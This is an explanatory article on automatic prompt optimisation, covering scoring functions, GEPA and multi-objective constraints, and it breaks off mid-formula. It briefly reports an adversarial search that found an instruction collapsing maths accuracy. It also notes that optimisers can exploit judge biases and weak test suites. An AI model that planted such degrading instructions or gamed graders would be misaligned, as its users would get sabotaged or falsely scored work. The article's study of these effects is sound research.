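# Objectives and natural-language constraints in automatic prompt optimisation

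## What an automatic prompt search does

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a computer search to find the instructions that get the best results from an AI model. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People steer it with a prompt, the text that comes before the material it has to work on. A prompt can be a single instruction, such as "Translate this letter into French", or a page of standing instructions (a system prompt) that a company puts before every customer message. Small changes in wording can change the results considerably, in ways that are hard to predict, so engineers write a prompt, look at the output, change a sentence and try again. An automatic search does this trial and error by machine.

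An automatic prompt search changes only the text given to a language model, called the task model. It does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output and that ordinary training adjusts. In most current methods, a second language model, the optimiser model, suggests the new wordings. The two can be copies of the same model.

One reason to automate prompt writing is that people otherwise have to repeat it at every model upgrade. Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues point out in *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) that a prompt that works well with one model may work poorly with its successor.

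### The problem as a formula

Nearly all methods start from the same statement of the problem. Take a set $D$ of examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ with the right answer $y$. Write $f_p(x)$ for the task model's output when it reads prompt $p$ together with $x$, and let $s$ be a scoring function that gives 1 for a perfect output, 0 for a useless one and perhaps something in between. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, then define the value of a prompt as its average score:

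$$V(p) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} s(f_p(x), y)$$

The search looks for the $p$ with the largest $V(p)$. In the language of optimisation, $V$ is the objective.

People want a prompt that does well on all the inputs the model will receive. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) expresses this goal as maximising the expected score over all possible question-answer pairs. Nobody can compute that expectation, so the search uses the average score on a few dozen or a few hundred examples instead. A lot of the difficulty in this field comes from that substitution, and much of the rest comes from the score $s$, which is also only a proxy for what somebody wanted.

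### Two rounds on a small task

An automatic prompt search repeatedly proposes prompts, scores them, keeps the good ones and uses those to propose new prompts. The invented example that follows uses the method from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023).

Suppose a shop wants a model to sort complaints into billing, delivery and product faults. Its staff have labelled 200 complaints. An engineer splits these into 50 for training, 50 for validation and 100 for a final test, and starts with the prompt "Sort this complaint into billing, delivery or product." With this prompt, the model sorts 35 of the 50 validation complaints correctly.

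In the first round, the task model classifies 20 of the training complaints and gets six wrong. Four of the six come from customers who want refunds for parcels that never arrived. Staff filed these under delivery, but the model chose billing. The optimiser model receives the prompt and the six failures, and is asked to describe what is wrong with the prompt. It writes a short critique, known as textual feedback, pointing out that the prompt gives no rule for complaints that involve both money and a parcel. It is then asked to rewrite the prompt to fix this, and produces three versions. The search tests each version on the 50 validation complaints and keeps the best one. The second round does the same with a fresh batch of training complaints, where the remaining errors mostly concern goods that broke in transit.

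| Round | Change to the prompt | Right out of 50 (validation) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 35 |
| 1 | "If a parcel is late or missing, choose delivery, even if the customer wants a refund." | 41 (kept) |
| 1 | "Go by the first problem the customer mentions." | 36 |
| 1 | Same instruction in other words | 35 |
| 2 | Adds: "Goods that arrive broken count as product." | 44 (kept) |
| 2 | Adds a long list of special cases | 40 |

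The engineer stops there and runs the starting prompt and the winning prompt on the 100 test complaints. The starting prompt gets 71 right and the winning prompt gets 84.

The two sentences that the search added are readable and informative, though mostly about the shop. They state a filing convention that the staff followed but the first prompt left out. Pryzant and colleagues describe their own gains similarly, saying that their search used data to turn vague task descriptions into more precise labelling instructions.

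Real systems implement each step differently. Pryzant and colleagues kept four prompts per round, a procedure called beam search, because a prompt that looks second best now may lead to a better one later. On the task of spotting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), beam search reached an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 0.85. Following a single line of revisions reached 0.82, and generating candidates in a single round reached 0.80. The gaps on their other tasks were similar or smaller. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) keeps a single prompt and replaces it only if a new candidate improves the validation score.

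Scoring prompts accounts for much of the cost of a search. Testing 100 candidates on 300 validation examples takes 30,000 runs of the task model. Zhou and Cheng therefore first test each new prompt only on the few training questions that led to the revision. Prompts that improve results on those questions enter a pool of 100, and only 20 of the pool are tested on the full validation set. This method raised accuracy over the starting prompt by up to 11.22 percentage points. Using a trained predictor to choose the 20 did not consistently beat choosing them at random.

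### Why the examples come in three sets

In the complaints example, the winning prompt scored 88% on the validation set and 84% on the test set. A drop like that is normal, and it is why there is a test set.

If twenty prompts are each right on 80% of complaints in general, their scores on 50 validation examples will still differ by luck. If their errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 90% on average, and the engineer would report a ten-point improvement that doesn't exist. Similar prompts share some of their errors, which shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. The more prompts a search tries, the more luck inflates the best score. A fair estimate requires examples that played no part in choosing the prompt.

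Choosing a revision by its training score would be even worse, because the optimiser model was given the training complaints and can write a rule that fits four of them and nothing else. Each set therefore has a separate use. In the PE2-style procedure of *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), the training half supplies failures for the optimiser model to analyse, the validation half is used to choose a revision, and the separate test set is used only once, at the end. Some methods use one set for the first two purposes. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) searches for the highest validation score and reports results on a held-out test set, which is sound as long as nobody reports the validation score as the result.

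### Prompts in words and prompts in numbers

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. An automatic prompt search can look for either tokens or vectors.

A hard prompt consists of actual tokens, while a soft prompt consists of learned vectors that need not correspond to any word. Soft prompts are easier to optimise because the search can change a vector by a tiny amount and use calculus to work out which way to move it. But Deng, Wang and colleagues note in *RLPrompt* (2022) that people can hardly make sense of soft prompts, that they don't carry over to other models, and that training them requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model over the internet usually withhold. Hard prompts avoid these limits in principle, and anyone can paste one into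 another model, but a string of real tokens can still be nonsense to a reader.

Searching over discrete tokens is much harder. There is nothing halfway between "refund" and "parcel", so the search has to jump from one token to another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ different five-token prompts, far too many to try them all.

### Log-likelihood and perplexity

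Before turning to how methods cope with that, it helps to have two measures of how expected a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Take the three-token text "Sort this complaint", and suppose the model gives "Sort" a probability of 1/8, then "this" 1/2, then "complaint" 1/4. The probability of the whole text is the product, 1/64. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of the text is

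$$\ln\tfrac{1}{8} + \ln\tfrac{1}{2} + \ln\tfrac{1}{4} \approx -4.16$$

Longer texts nearly always have lower log-likelihoods because they have more tokens. Perplexity corrects for this by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, flipping the sign and undoing the logarithm. Here that gives $e^{4.16/3} = 4$, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If the same words in a scrambled order each had a probability of 1/1000, the log-likelihood would be about −20.7 and the perplexity 1,000. Text with lower perplexity is more predictable to the model and often, but not always, more natural.

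Prompt search uses these measures in two ways. The first is to measure how probable the *right answer* is, given the prompt. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues tried this as a score alongside plain accuracy, hoping for a finer signal. If a new prompt raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40% while some wrong answer remains more probable, accuracy doesn't change, but the log-likelihood rises from about −2.3 to −0.9. The second is to measure how probable the *prompt* is, as a check on whether it looks like language. Even a prompt that makes the right answer very probable can score very badly on this check.

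### Three ways of proposing candidates

The oldest of the three approaches uses gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input would raise some quantity fastest. In Shin, Razeghi and colleagues' *AutoPrompt* (2020), that quantity is the log-likelihood of the right label. The method works on one position in the prompt at a time. It uses the gradient to estimate how each token in the vocabulary would change the log-likelihood, runs the model on the ten or hundred most promising tokens, and keeps the best.

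Deng and colleagues' RLPrompt replaces the gradient with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. A small policy network picks the tokens one by one, the task model tries out the finished prompt, and the score rewards the policy network for choices that did well. The task model can stay a black box, but the resulting prompts, two or five tokens long in the classification experiments, are often gibberish. *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how later work in this line moved from single tokens to rewarding whole paraphrases.

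The third approach, which includes most current methods, uses an optimiser model to write the prompts. It began with APE, the Automatic Prompt Engineer of Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, which gives a language model some inputs and outputs and prompts it for an instruction that could have produced them. Across 24 simple language tasks, APE's instructions averaged 0.810 and those of human prompt writers 0.749, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of scores. Generating further variations on the best instructions added little, and the top-scoring instruction tended to stay the same from round to round. This is some evidence that rewording alone soon stops helping, and that a search needs information about what went wrong.

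Critiques supply this. APO, the method from Pryzant and colleagues used in the complaints example, beat an APE-style search by 3.9% on average over four classification tasks, and the starting prompt by 15.3%. Pryzant and colleagues call these results preliminary; they come from an early-2023 model, with 150 test examples per task. Critiques are still used in prompt optimisation. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) identifies three families among today's rewriting methods: those that work from critiques of errors, those that breed and combine a population of prompts, and those that learn from the history of earlier attempts. Several methods mix these, including GEPA, which pairs critiques with an evolving pool of prompts.

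### How many people use it

Few deployed agents use automatic prompt optimisation, as far as anyone has measured. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied deployed agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for real users. Of the 53 systems whose builders answered the question about prompts, 9% used a prompt optimiser, 34% used prompts written entirely by hand, and 45% used prompts that people had drafted with a language model's help. Of 20 teams interviewed separately, one had explored automatic optimisation.

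Nine per cent of 53 is about five systems, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 20%. The data date from April to November 2025. Respondents came largely through Berkeley events, an online course and the authors' professional networks. They were probably likelier than most people to have heard of these tools, so the figure may be too high. A newer and larger survey, Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), reports only that most respondents adapt a model's behaviour by updating their prompts, without separating those who let an optimiser do it. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports that this survey drew 1,048 responses and that 61% of respondents had built their own tools for managing prompts.

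The practitioners Pan and colleagues interviewed said they prioritised controllable, interpretable methods that let them iterate quickly. Pan and colleagues guess that black-box optimisation also adds engineering work. Current methods produce ordinary English, but the result is still less interpretable than a handwritten prompt, whose writer knows why each sentence is there. The search keeps a prompt because the whole of it scored well, so a reader cannot tell which sentences contributed to the score.

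## Choosing the score to maximise

An automatic prompt search keeps any wording that raises the score, so the score largely determines what kind of prompt it produces. In the complaints example, the score was the share of complaints that the model sorted the same way the staff had. This kind of score works when every input has a short correct answer, but not for summaries or advice, where nobody can list the right answers in advance.

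The formula for a prompt's value works with any scoring function. The score can come from a few lines of code that compare two strings, from another model, or from a person. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, also average the score over the random variation in the model's outputs.

### Exact match

Exact match gives an output 1 if it is the same as the reference answer and 0 if it isn't:

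$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_p(x) = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program usually tidies the output and the reference before comparing them. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) strip articles and punctuation from short factual answers, and on maths problems they compare only the contents of the model's box command. For factual answers they also give partial credit with a word-level F1 score. If $P$ is the fraction of the output's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the output, then $F1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. The answer "Eiffel Tower in Paris" against the reference "Eiffel Tower" has $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, so it scores 0.67 on F1 but 0 on exact match.

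Exact match unintentionally rewards answers for following the reference's format. When Giummarra and colleagues optimised a prompt for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the winning prompt told the model to print only the boxed answer, to prefer exact values to decimals and to write multiple-choice answers as a letter in brackets. Accuracy on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, while the share of responses with a readable boxed answer rose from 90.4% to 94.0%. They attribute this gain mainly to better presentation of answers. That is a real improvement if another program will read the box, but it is weak evidence that the prompt made the model better at maths.

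Formatting errors can also sharply lower a score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ran its optimiser in reverse to find an instruction that would hurt GPT-5 Mini's performance on competition maths without contradicting the task. The resulting instruction scattered trivia about honey and the Nile around the formatting rule. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and most responses ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

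Exact match suits classification, data extraction and sums, provided somebody has labelled some examples.

### The probability of the right answer

Accuracy ignores how close the model came. The log-likelihood of the right answer doesn't:

$$s = \ln P(y \mid x, p)$$

Suppose the model answers four questions with two possible answers each, and always chooses the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. The table shows the probability it assigns to the right answer under three invented prompts.

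| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 3 of 4 | −0.31 |
| Prompt B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 3 of 4 | −1.02 |
| Prompt C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 of 4 | −0.42 |

Prompts A and B have the same accuracy, but A is close to getting the fourth question right, while a small change in wording could make three of B's correct answers wrong. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, which is valuable to know when there are only a few dozen validation examples.

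In the same table, prompt C beats prompt B on log-likelihood although it gets fewer questions right, because the logarithm heavily penalises B's confident mistake on Q4. Whether C is worse depends on how people will run the model. If the model picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, as many deployed models do, C will be right 70% of the time and B 44%.

This score also depends on the exact wording of the reference, so a model that is more likely to write "NYC" scores lower when the reference is "New York". Computing it requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't supply. It is also awkward for models that reason at length before answering, since the answer's probability then depends on whatever reasoning the model happened to write. It works best with a small labelled set, a fixed list of possible answers and a model running on the user's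 own machines.

### Checks that a program can run

Some tasks have no single right answer, but a program can still tell good outputs from bad. It can run code against tests, count the words in a summary or check that each step of a plan is legal. The score is then $s = R(x, f_p(x))$, where the verifier $R$ returns 1 or 0 and needs no reference answer. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) uses such scores for puzzles, reasoning problems and block-stacking plans.

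A verifier rewards flawed outputs when its checks miss the flaws. For example, a prompt can lead a model to write code that passes the tests but fails in cases they don't cover. The original block-stacking task was ambiguous, so Singhal and colleagues tested on a stricter variant that also requires the shortest possible plan.

They also found that many questions don't help compare prompts, because the model gets them right, or wrong, whatever the instructions. Removing these questions cut the training data by up to half on some benchmarks. Such questions waste effort with every kind of score, but automatic checks take little compute, which makes it practical to identify the useful ones. Where a good verifier exists, it is usually the best choice.

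### Learned reward models

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how much people will like an answer. Its developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which one is better, and fit the network with the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score the network gives an answer. If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance that people prefer $a$ is 50%. This rises to 73% if $a$ scores 1 higher and 88% if it scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A prompt search can then use $s = r(x, f_p(x))$, which needs only inputs, though someone must already have collected the comparisons to train the network.

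A reward model can give very different scores to answers with similar content. In *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) used one to choose among responses to a question about what to do in Atlantic City. A paragraph listing the boardwalk, casinos and beaches scored 82, while a numbered list of much the same attractions scored 180. Lin and colleagues describe the list as better organised and more detailed, and perhaps it is, but a prompt search that maximised this score would probably end up asking for numbered lists everywhere. A reward model makes sense for open-ended answers if the people who supplied the comparisons it was trained on wanted roughly what the eventual users want.

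### An LLM judge with written criteria

An LLM judge needs no training data. It takes the input, the output and a set of criteria $C$ written in ordinary language, and returns a grade $s = J(x, f_p(x), C)$. Anyone can change how outputs are graded by editing the criteria.

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, had a judge grade answers to real search questions from 1 to 5, then tested how much the grades depended on that judge. Prompts from their method scored 0.18 points higher than a rival method's under the original judge and 0.09 to 0.20 points higher under four others. Ten human raters also compared answers on 20 questions where the judge's grades differed, and on average 87% of them agreed with the judge. This is decent evidence that the grades reflected something people care about, though 20 questions is a small sample.

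Judges tend to favour long answers and a familiar style, and an optimiser can learn to exploit these preferences. Grades are also coarse. Good prompts in this study averaged around 4.5 out of 5, which leaves little room to tell them apart. A judge with criteria is useful when people can state what they want but can't write a program to check it.

### Preferences between two outputs

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a grade. When Wu and colleagues had a judge choose from a pool of 50 prompts, comparing pairs led to a better prompt than grading from 1 to 5 in seven of eight cases. For prompts $p$ and $q$, the quantity to estimate is

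$$\mu(p, q) = \text{the share of inputs on which the output from } p \text{ beats the output from } q$$

Comparing prompts in pairs requires only inputs and someone to judge which output is better. But 50 prompts make 1,225 pairs, each of which needs many comparisons, so a method has to choose which pairs to compare and how to turn the wins into a ranking.

Lin and colleagues consider the problem for human users, who might tolerate a few dozen comparisons. Their method assumes that each prompt has a hidden quality $u$, and that users choose between prompts according to the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, with $u$ in place of $r$. A small neural network estimates $u$ from the choices so far. For the next comparison, the method pairs the prompt with the highest estimate with a second prompt that scores highly on its estimate plus a bonus for being unlike those already tried. At the end, it returns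 the prompt with the highest estimate among those it has shown. On an antonym task, the method's chosen prompt changed over ten rounds from "add the prefix 'un-'" (45% accuracy) to "provide the opposite of the given words" (70%).

In these experiments, Lin and colleagues simulated all the users' choices from accuracy, image similarity or a reward model, so the simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes. Real users may be less consistent.

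The Prompt Duel Optimizer of Wu and colleagues replaces the user with an LLM judge and counts the wins for each pair of prompts. It chooses which pairs to compare by Double Thompson Sampling. This method first shortlists the prompts that could still turn out to beat the most opponents, using more optimistic estimates for pairs that have rarely met. It then draws a random but plausible win rate for each pair. After three wins and one loss these draws vary widely around 0.67, and after 30 wins and ten losses they stay close to 0.74. The method picks the shortlisted prompt that beats the most opponents in this draw. Its opponent is the prompt with the highest win rate against it in a fresh draw, excluding those the first prompt has already clearly beaten.

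The ranking counts how many opponents each prompt beats more than half the time, which is its Copeland score. The average win rate breaks ties. In this invented example, each cell gives the win rate of the prompt in that row:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Opponents beaten | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.63 |
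| C | 0.55 | 0.30 | – | 0.60 | 2 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – | 0 | 0.30 |

Prompt A beats prompt B, B beats prompt C, and C beats A, so no prompt beats all the others. B wins on the tie-break, even though it loses to A.

On reasoning tasks, the optimiser starts with 20 prompts and runs 30 rounds of 25 comparisons. During these rounds, it twice replaces the ten weakest prompts with ten variants of the best three. It had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 tasks among methods that use no labels. On a task about geometric shapes, however, the prompt the judge ranked highest scored 59.8%, while choosing from the same prompts with labels gave 71.2%. The judge was the weak point, picking the correct answer only 59% of the time when two prompts led to different answers on this task. A stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did so 87% of the time.

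When two prompts gave the same answer, the judge compared their reasoning, so style could again influence the result. In one example, both prompts answered correctly and the judge chose the one with the more concise explanation. Preferences are a good choice when there are no labels and quality is easier to recognise than to define. Anyone with even a few labels should probably save them for choosing the final prompt.

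### What written feedback adds

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information per run. If the model misfiles a complaint, the optimiser model has to guess why from a score of 0, whereas a comment such as "the parcel never arrived, and staff file that under delivery" identifies the missing rule.

Scoring programs often discard text that could help explain a score. For example, a compiler prints an error message, but the scoring program reduces the failure to a 0. Agrawal and colleagues therefore have the scoring function return any text produced during scoring along with the number. In their question-answering task, the text lists the documents the system still has to find, and in their instruction-following task, it lists the rules the answer broke. The text can also include comments from people who graded the outputs. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) similarly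 adds written feedback to pairwise preferences.

*MAGE* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the value of written feedback. It includes a test of OPRO, which shows the optimiser model earlier prompts with only their scores. OPRO never improved on its starting prompt and stayed at 62.4%. But a fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step working reached 70.0%, higher than every method that used written feedback. Those methods also need a numerical score to decide which prompts to keep.

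### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is the best-known method built around written feedback. It starts with a pool that contains only the initial prompt, and repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the task model on a few training examples, three in the main experiments.
2. It records everything the model wrote, including its reasoning and any use of tools, together with the score and the written feedback.
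3. The optimiser model reads the prompt and these records, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. Its instructions ask it to include every niche fact about the task, as well as any general strategy that worked.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few examples. If the score doesn't improve, it discards the prompt. If it does, GEPA scores the prompt on every validation example and adds it to the pool.

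When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. If a system uses several prompts, GEPA rewrites them one at a time.

Unusually, GEPA treats each validation example as a separate objective when it picks a prompt to rewrite. It keeps the prompts on the Pareto front, so a prompt with a mediocre average can stay if it scores best on a few examples. Suppose prompt 1 gets the first three of four examples right, prompt 2 gets the last two right, and prompt 3 gets the first and third right. GEPA drops prompt 3 because prompt 1 does at least as well on every example and better on the second. It keeps prompt 2, despite its lower average, because only prompt 2 gets the fourth example right. Prompt 1 is best or joint best on three examples and prompt 2 on two, so GEPA rewrites prompt 1 with probability 3/5 and prompt 2 with probability 2/5.

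With this rule, GEPA gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts on four tasks, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for beam search, the procedure used by Pryzant and colleagues.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to the same question and adjusts the model's weights to favour those that score above the group's average. They used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, as the task model and gave GRPO 24,000 runs on each task.

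| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise rules for the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
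| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA led GRPO by about six points on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the prompts control how the system searches for documents; on the other four tasks the average lead is under one point. Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer runs, but that figure counts only the runs before GEPA found its best prompt on IFBench. GEPA's full search budgets were 3 to 13 times smaller than GRPO's.

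On the commercial model GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points on average, compared with 6.1 for TextGrad, another method based on written critiques, and 5.6 for MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and worked examples together. The GEPA runs for that comparison cost $86.

GRPO improved the HotpotQA score by only one point in 24,000 runs, so a better-tuned version might have done much better against GEPA. The main experiments also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, although full training on a simplified HoVer task left a similar gap. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with GEPA, says that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. In its experiments, alternating the two did better than either alone. On a hard version of HoVer, it estimates that accuracy would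 level off at 25.0% with the combination and 17.3% with reinforcement learning alone. GEPA's main advantage therefore seems to be that it makes large gains in few runs.

### Later tests of GEPA

The October 2026 replication by Giummarra and colleagues used two newer models and got mixed results. On MATH-500, GEPA raised accuracy by 5.6 points on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 7.6 points on Qwen3.8-27B, gains that chance would not easily explain. On HotpotQA, it lowered F1 by 0.6 points on DeepSeek and returned the starting prompt unchanged on Qwen. The HotpotQA results contradict the original result less directly than they seem to, because the replication gave the model the relevant passages along with some distracting ones. This left no search queries to improve, and the one-line starting prompt already scored above 0.81. Each result also comes from a single search, so the variation between runs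 is unknown.

Other studies found that GEPA's prompts overfit their training examples. *MAGE* attributes such a failure to a training set of only 30 examples, where a cluster of similar errors dominated the feedback. When *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested GEPA on command-line tasks, the prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, and much of it was lessons about individual tasks. The instruction to write down every niche fact may well encourage this.

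Evidence conflicts on whether optimised prompts transfer to other models. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3 8B and gained 9.0 points when they used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompt improved scores most on the model used in the search, and handwritten prompts beat it on some others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who switches models should at least compare the old prompt with a simple handwritten one.

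Newer methods have also overtaken GEPA on some benchmarks. *Explore More, Validate Less* tests variants of GEPA's loop that run fewer full validations, and one or another of them came first in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. In the RLPE experiments, Singhal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write prompts from ten examples of the task model's work. The small model's prompts beat GEPA's on two of three benchmarks, even though GEPA used a much larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write its prompts and a validation set to choose among them. On the third benchmark, which tests block-stacking plans, GEPA scored 50.8% and the small model 46.6%.

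## Combining accuracy with safety, cost and other requirements

Most prompts have to meet several requirements at once. A company wants its customer-service prompt to give correct answers, rarely give unsafe ones, and cost little to run. Each requirement can have its own score, but the search then needs a rule for comparing a more accurate prompt with a safer one.

### Four prompts and three rules

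Suppose an engineer has measured four prompts. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and safety is the share that are safe.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Safety | Weighted sum (0.7 and 0.3) | Safety at least 0.95? | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.872 | No | Yes |
| B | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.865 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.857 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.855 | Yes | No |

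A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for safety, A scores higher, although one in ten of its answers is unsafe. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B scores higher. Few people could say in advance which pair of weights matches their priorities.

A hard constraint sets a minimum for some scores and maximises another:

$$\max_p \; \mu_1(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_j(p) \ge \tau_j \text{ for every other objective } j$$

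Here $\mu_1$ is the average score on the main objective, and each $\tau_j$ is a threshold. A prompt is feasible if it meets every threshold. With a safety threshold of 0.95, A is not feasible, so the rule selects B, the most accurate of the rest. This rule suits legal limits and fixed budgets. It gives C no credit for being safer than B, and it would reject a prompt with a safety of 0.949 however accurate it was.

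A prompt is on the Pareto front if no other prompt is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. D is not on the front, because B is both safer and more accurate. Somebody still has to choose between A, B and C, but can now see the trade-offs. Going from A to B loses four points of accuracy and gains seven of safety, while going from B to C loses two points of accuracy and gains two of safety.

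Some prompts on the front never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. For example, a prompt E with an accuracy of 0.83 and a safety of 0.94 would be on the front, and a safety threshold of 0.93 would select it. But E scores higher than B only if the weight on accuracy is above 0.75, and higher than A only if that weight is below about 0.57, so no weighted sum selects E. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) describes moving a safety threshold as equivalent to changing a weight, which is true for smooth, outward-curving fronts but can fail for a small set of separate prompts.

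Fixed weights do more damage during a search, because they also determine which prompts are kept for rewriting. In *CRAFT*, Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "scalarization collapse" for searches that end up with prompts from one narrow part of the Pareto front. Their method uses one component to rewrite prompts for accuracy and another to condense them, and it keeps a population of prompts spread along the front. On six benchmarks, it retained both accurate prompts and cheap ones, while weighted sums covered narrower ranges.

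### Adjusting the weights as the search goes on

A search can also enforce thresholds by changing the weights whenever prompts break them. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, which stands for Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization, rank prompts by

$$J(p) = R(p) - \sum_i \lambda_i \,(C_i(p) - \tau_i)$$

where $R$ is the task score, $C_i$ is an average cost such as the rate of unsafe answers, $\tau_i$ is the limit on that cost, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight called a multiplier. After each round, every multiplier rises in proportion to how far the best prompts exceed the limit, or falls if they are within it. The optimiser model also sees the multipliers, so it knows which problems to fix first.

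In the four-prompt example, the limit on unsafe answers is 0.05. With a multiplier of 0.5, A scores 0.835 and B scores 0.830, so A leads. A exceeds the limit by 0.05, so a step size of 2 raises the multiplier to 0.6. A then scores 0.830 and B scores 0.832. If the next update uses only B, the multiplier drops to 0.56 and A leads again, so the engineer should still check the final prompt against the limit.

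Dong and colleagues tested their method on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with two task models. They set limits on requests for a human agent, unnecessary tool use and prompt length. Their method met every limit in all six settings. APO and GEPA, which they ran with an equally weighted sum of the scores, each met every limit in only one setting. MOPO, which ranks prompts by Pareto front, did not meet every limit in any setting. Its prompts were sometimes more accurate, and one missed only the length limit, at about 5,020 characters instead of 5,000.

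The rival methods were not designed to meet the limits, so their failure to do so is unsurprising. The accuracy figures also move in steps of 2.5 or 5 points, which suggests only 20 to 40 test tasks per setting. Still, the result illustrates a weakness of searching for a Pareto front, since a search that spreads its effort over the whole front may never find a feasible prompt. If it does find one, the front of the prompts found so far must contain a feasible prompt, because any prompt that beats a feasible one on every objective is also feasible.

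### How GENSEC finds the best feasible prompt

The engineer in the example already knew each prompt's scores. Measuring them takes many runs of the task model, most of which go to prompts that will lose. GENSEC, from Li and colleagues, starts with a fixed list of candidate prompts and a fixed number of runs, and tries to find the best feasible prompt within that budget:

1. A schedule fixes the number of rounds, the runs in each round and how many prompts survive it.
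2. In each round, GENSEC runs the surviving prompts on randomly drawn inputs and scores every output on both the main objective and the constraint.
3. It estimates each prompt's average scores. The simplest version takes the mean of the results. Another trains a small neural network to predict scores from a numerical summary of the prompt's text, so that runs of one prompt also inform the estimates for similar prompts.
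4. It ranks the prompts that appear feasible first, in order of their main score. Below them it ranks the others by how close they come to meeting the constraint.
5. It keeps the top of this list and eliminates the rest. The last round leaves one prompt.

With accurate estimates, GENSEC would rank the four example prompts B, D, C, A, so it would eliminate A, the most accurate prompt, first. If two prompts survive the round, it would also eliminate C, even though C is on the Pareto front and D isn't, because GENSEC searches only for the best feasible prompt.

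Li and colleagues prove that, when scores depend linearly on the prompt's features, the chance of missing the best feasible prompt $x^*$ shrinks exponentially as the budget grows. The speed depends on the smallest gap among the other prompts, where the gap for prompt $x$ is

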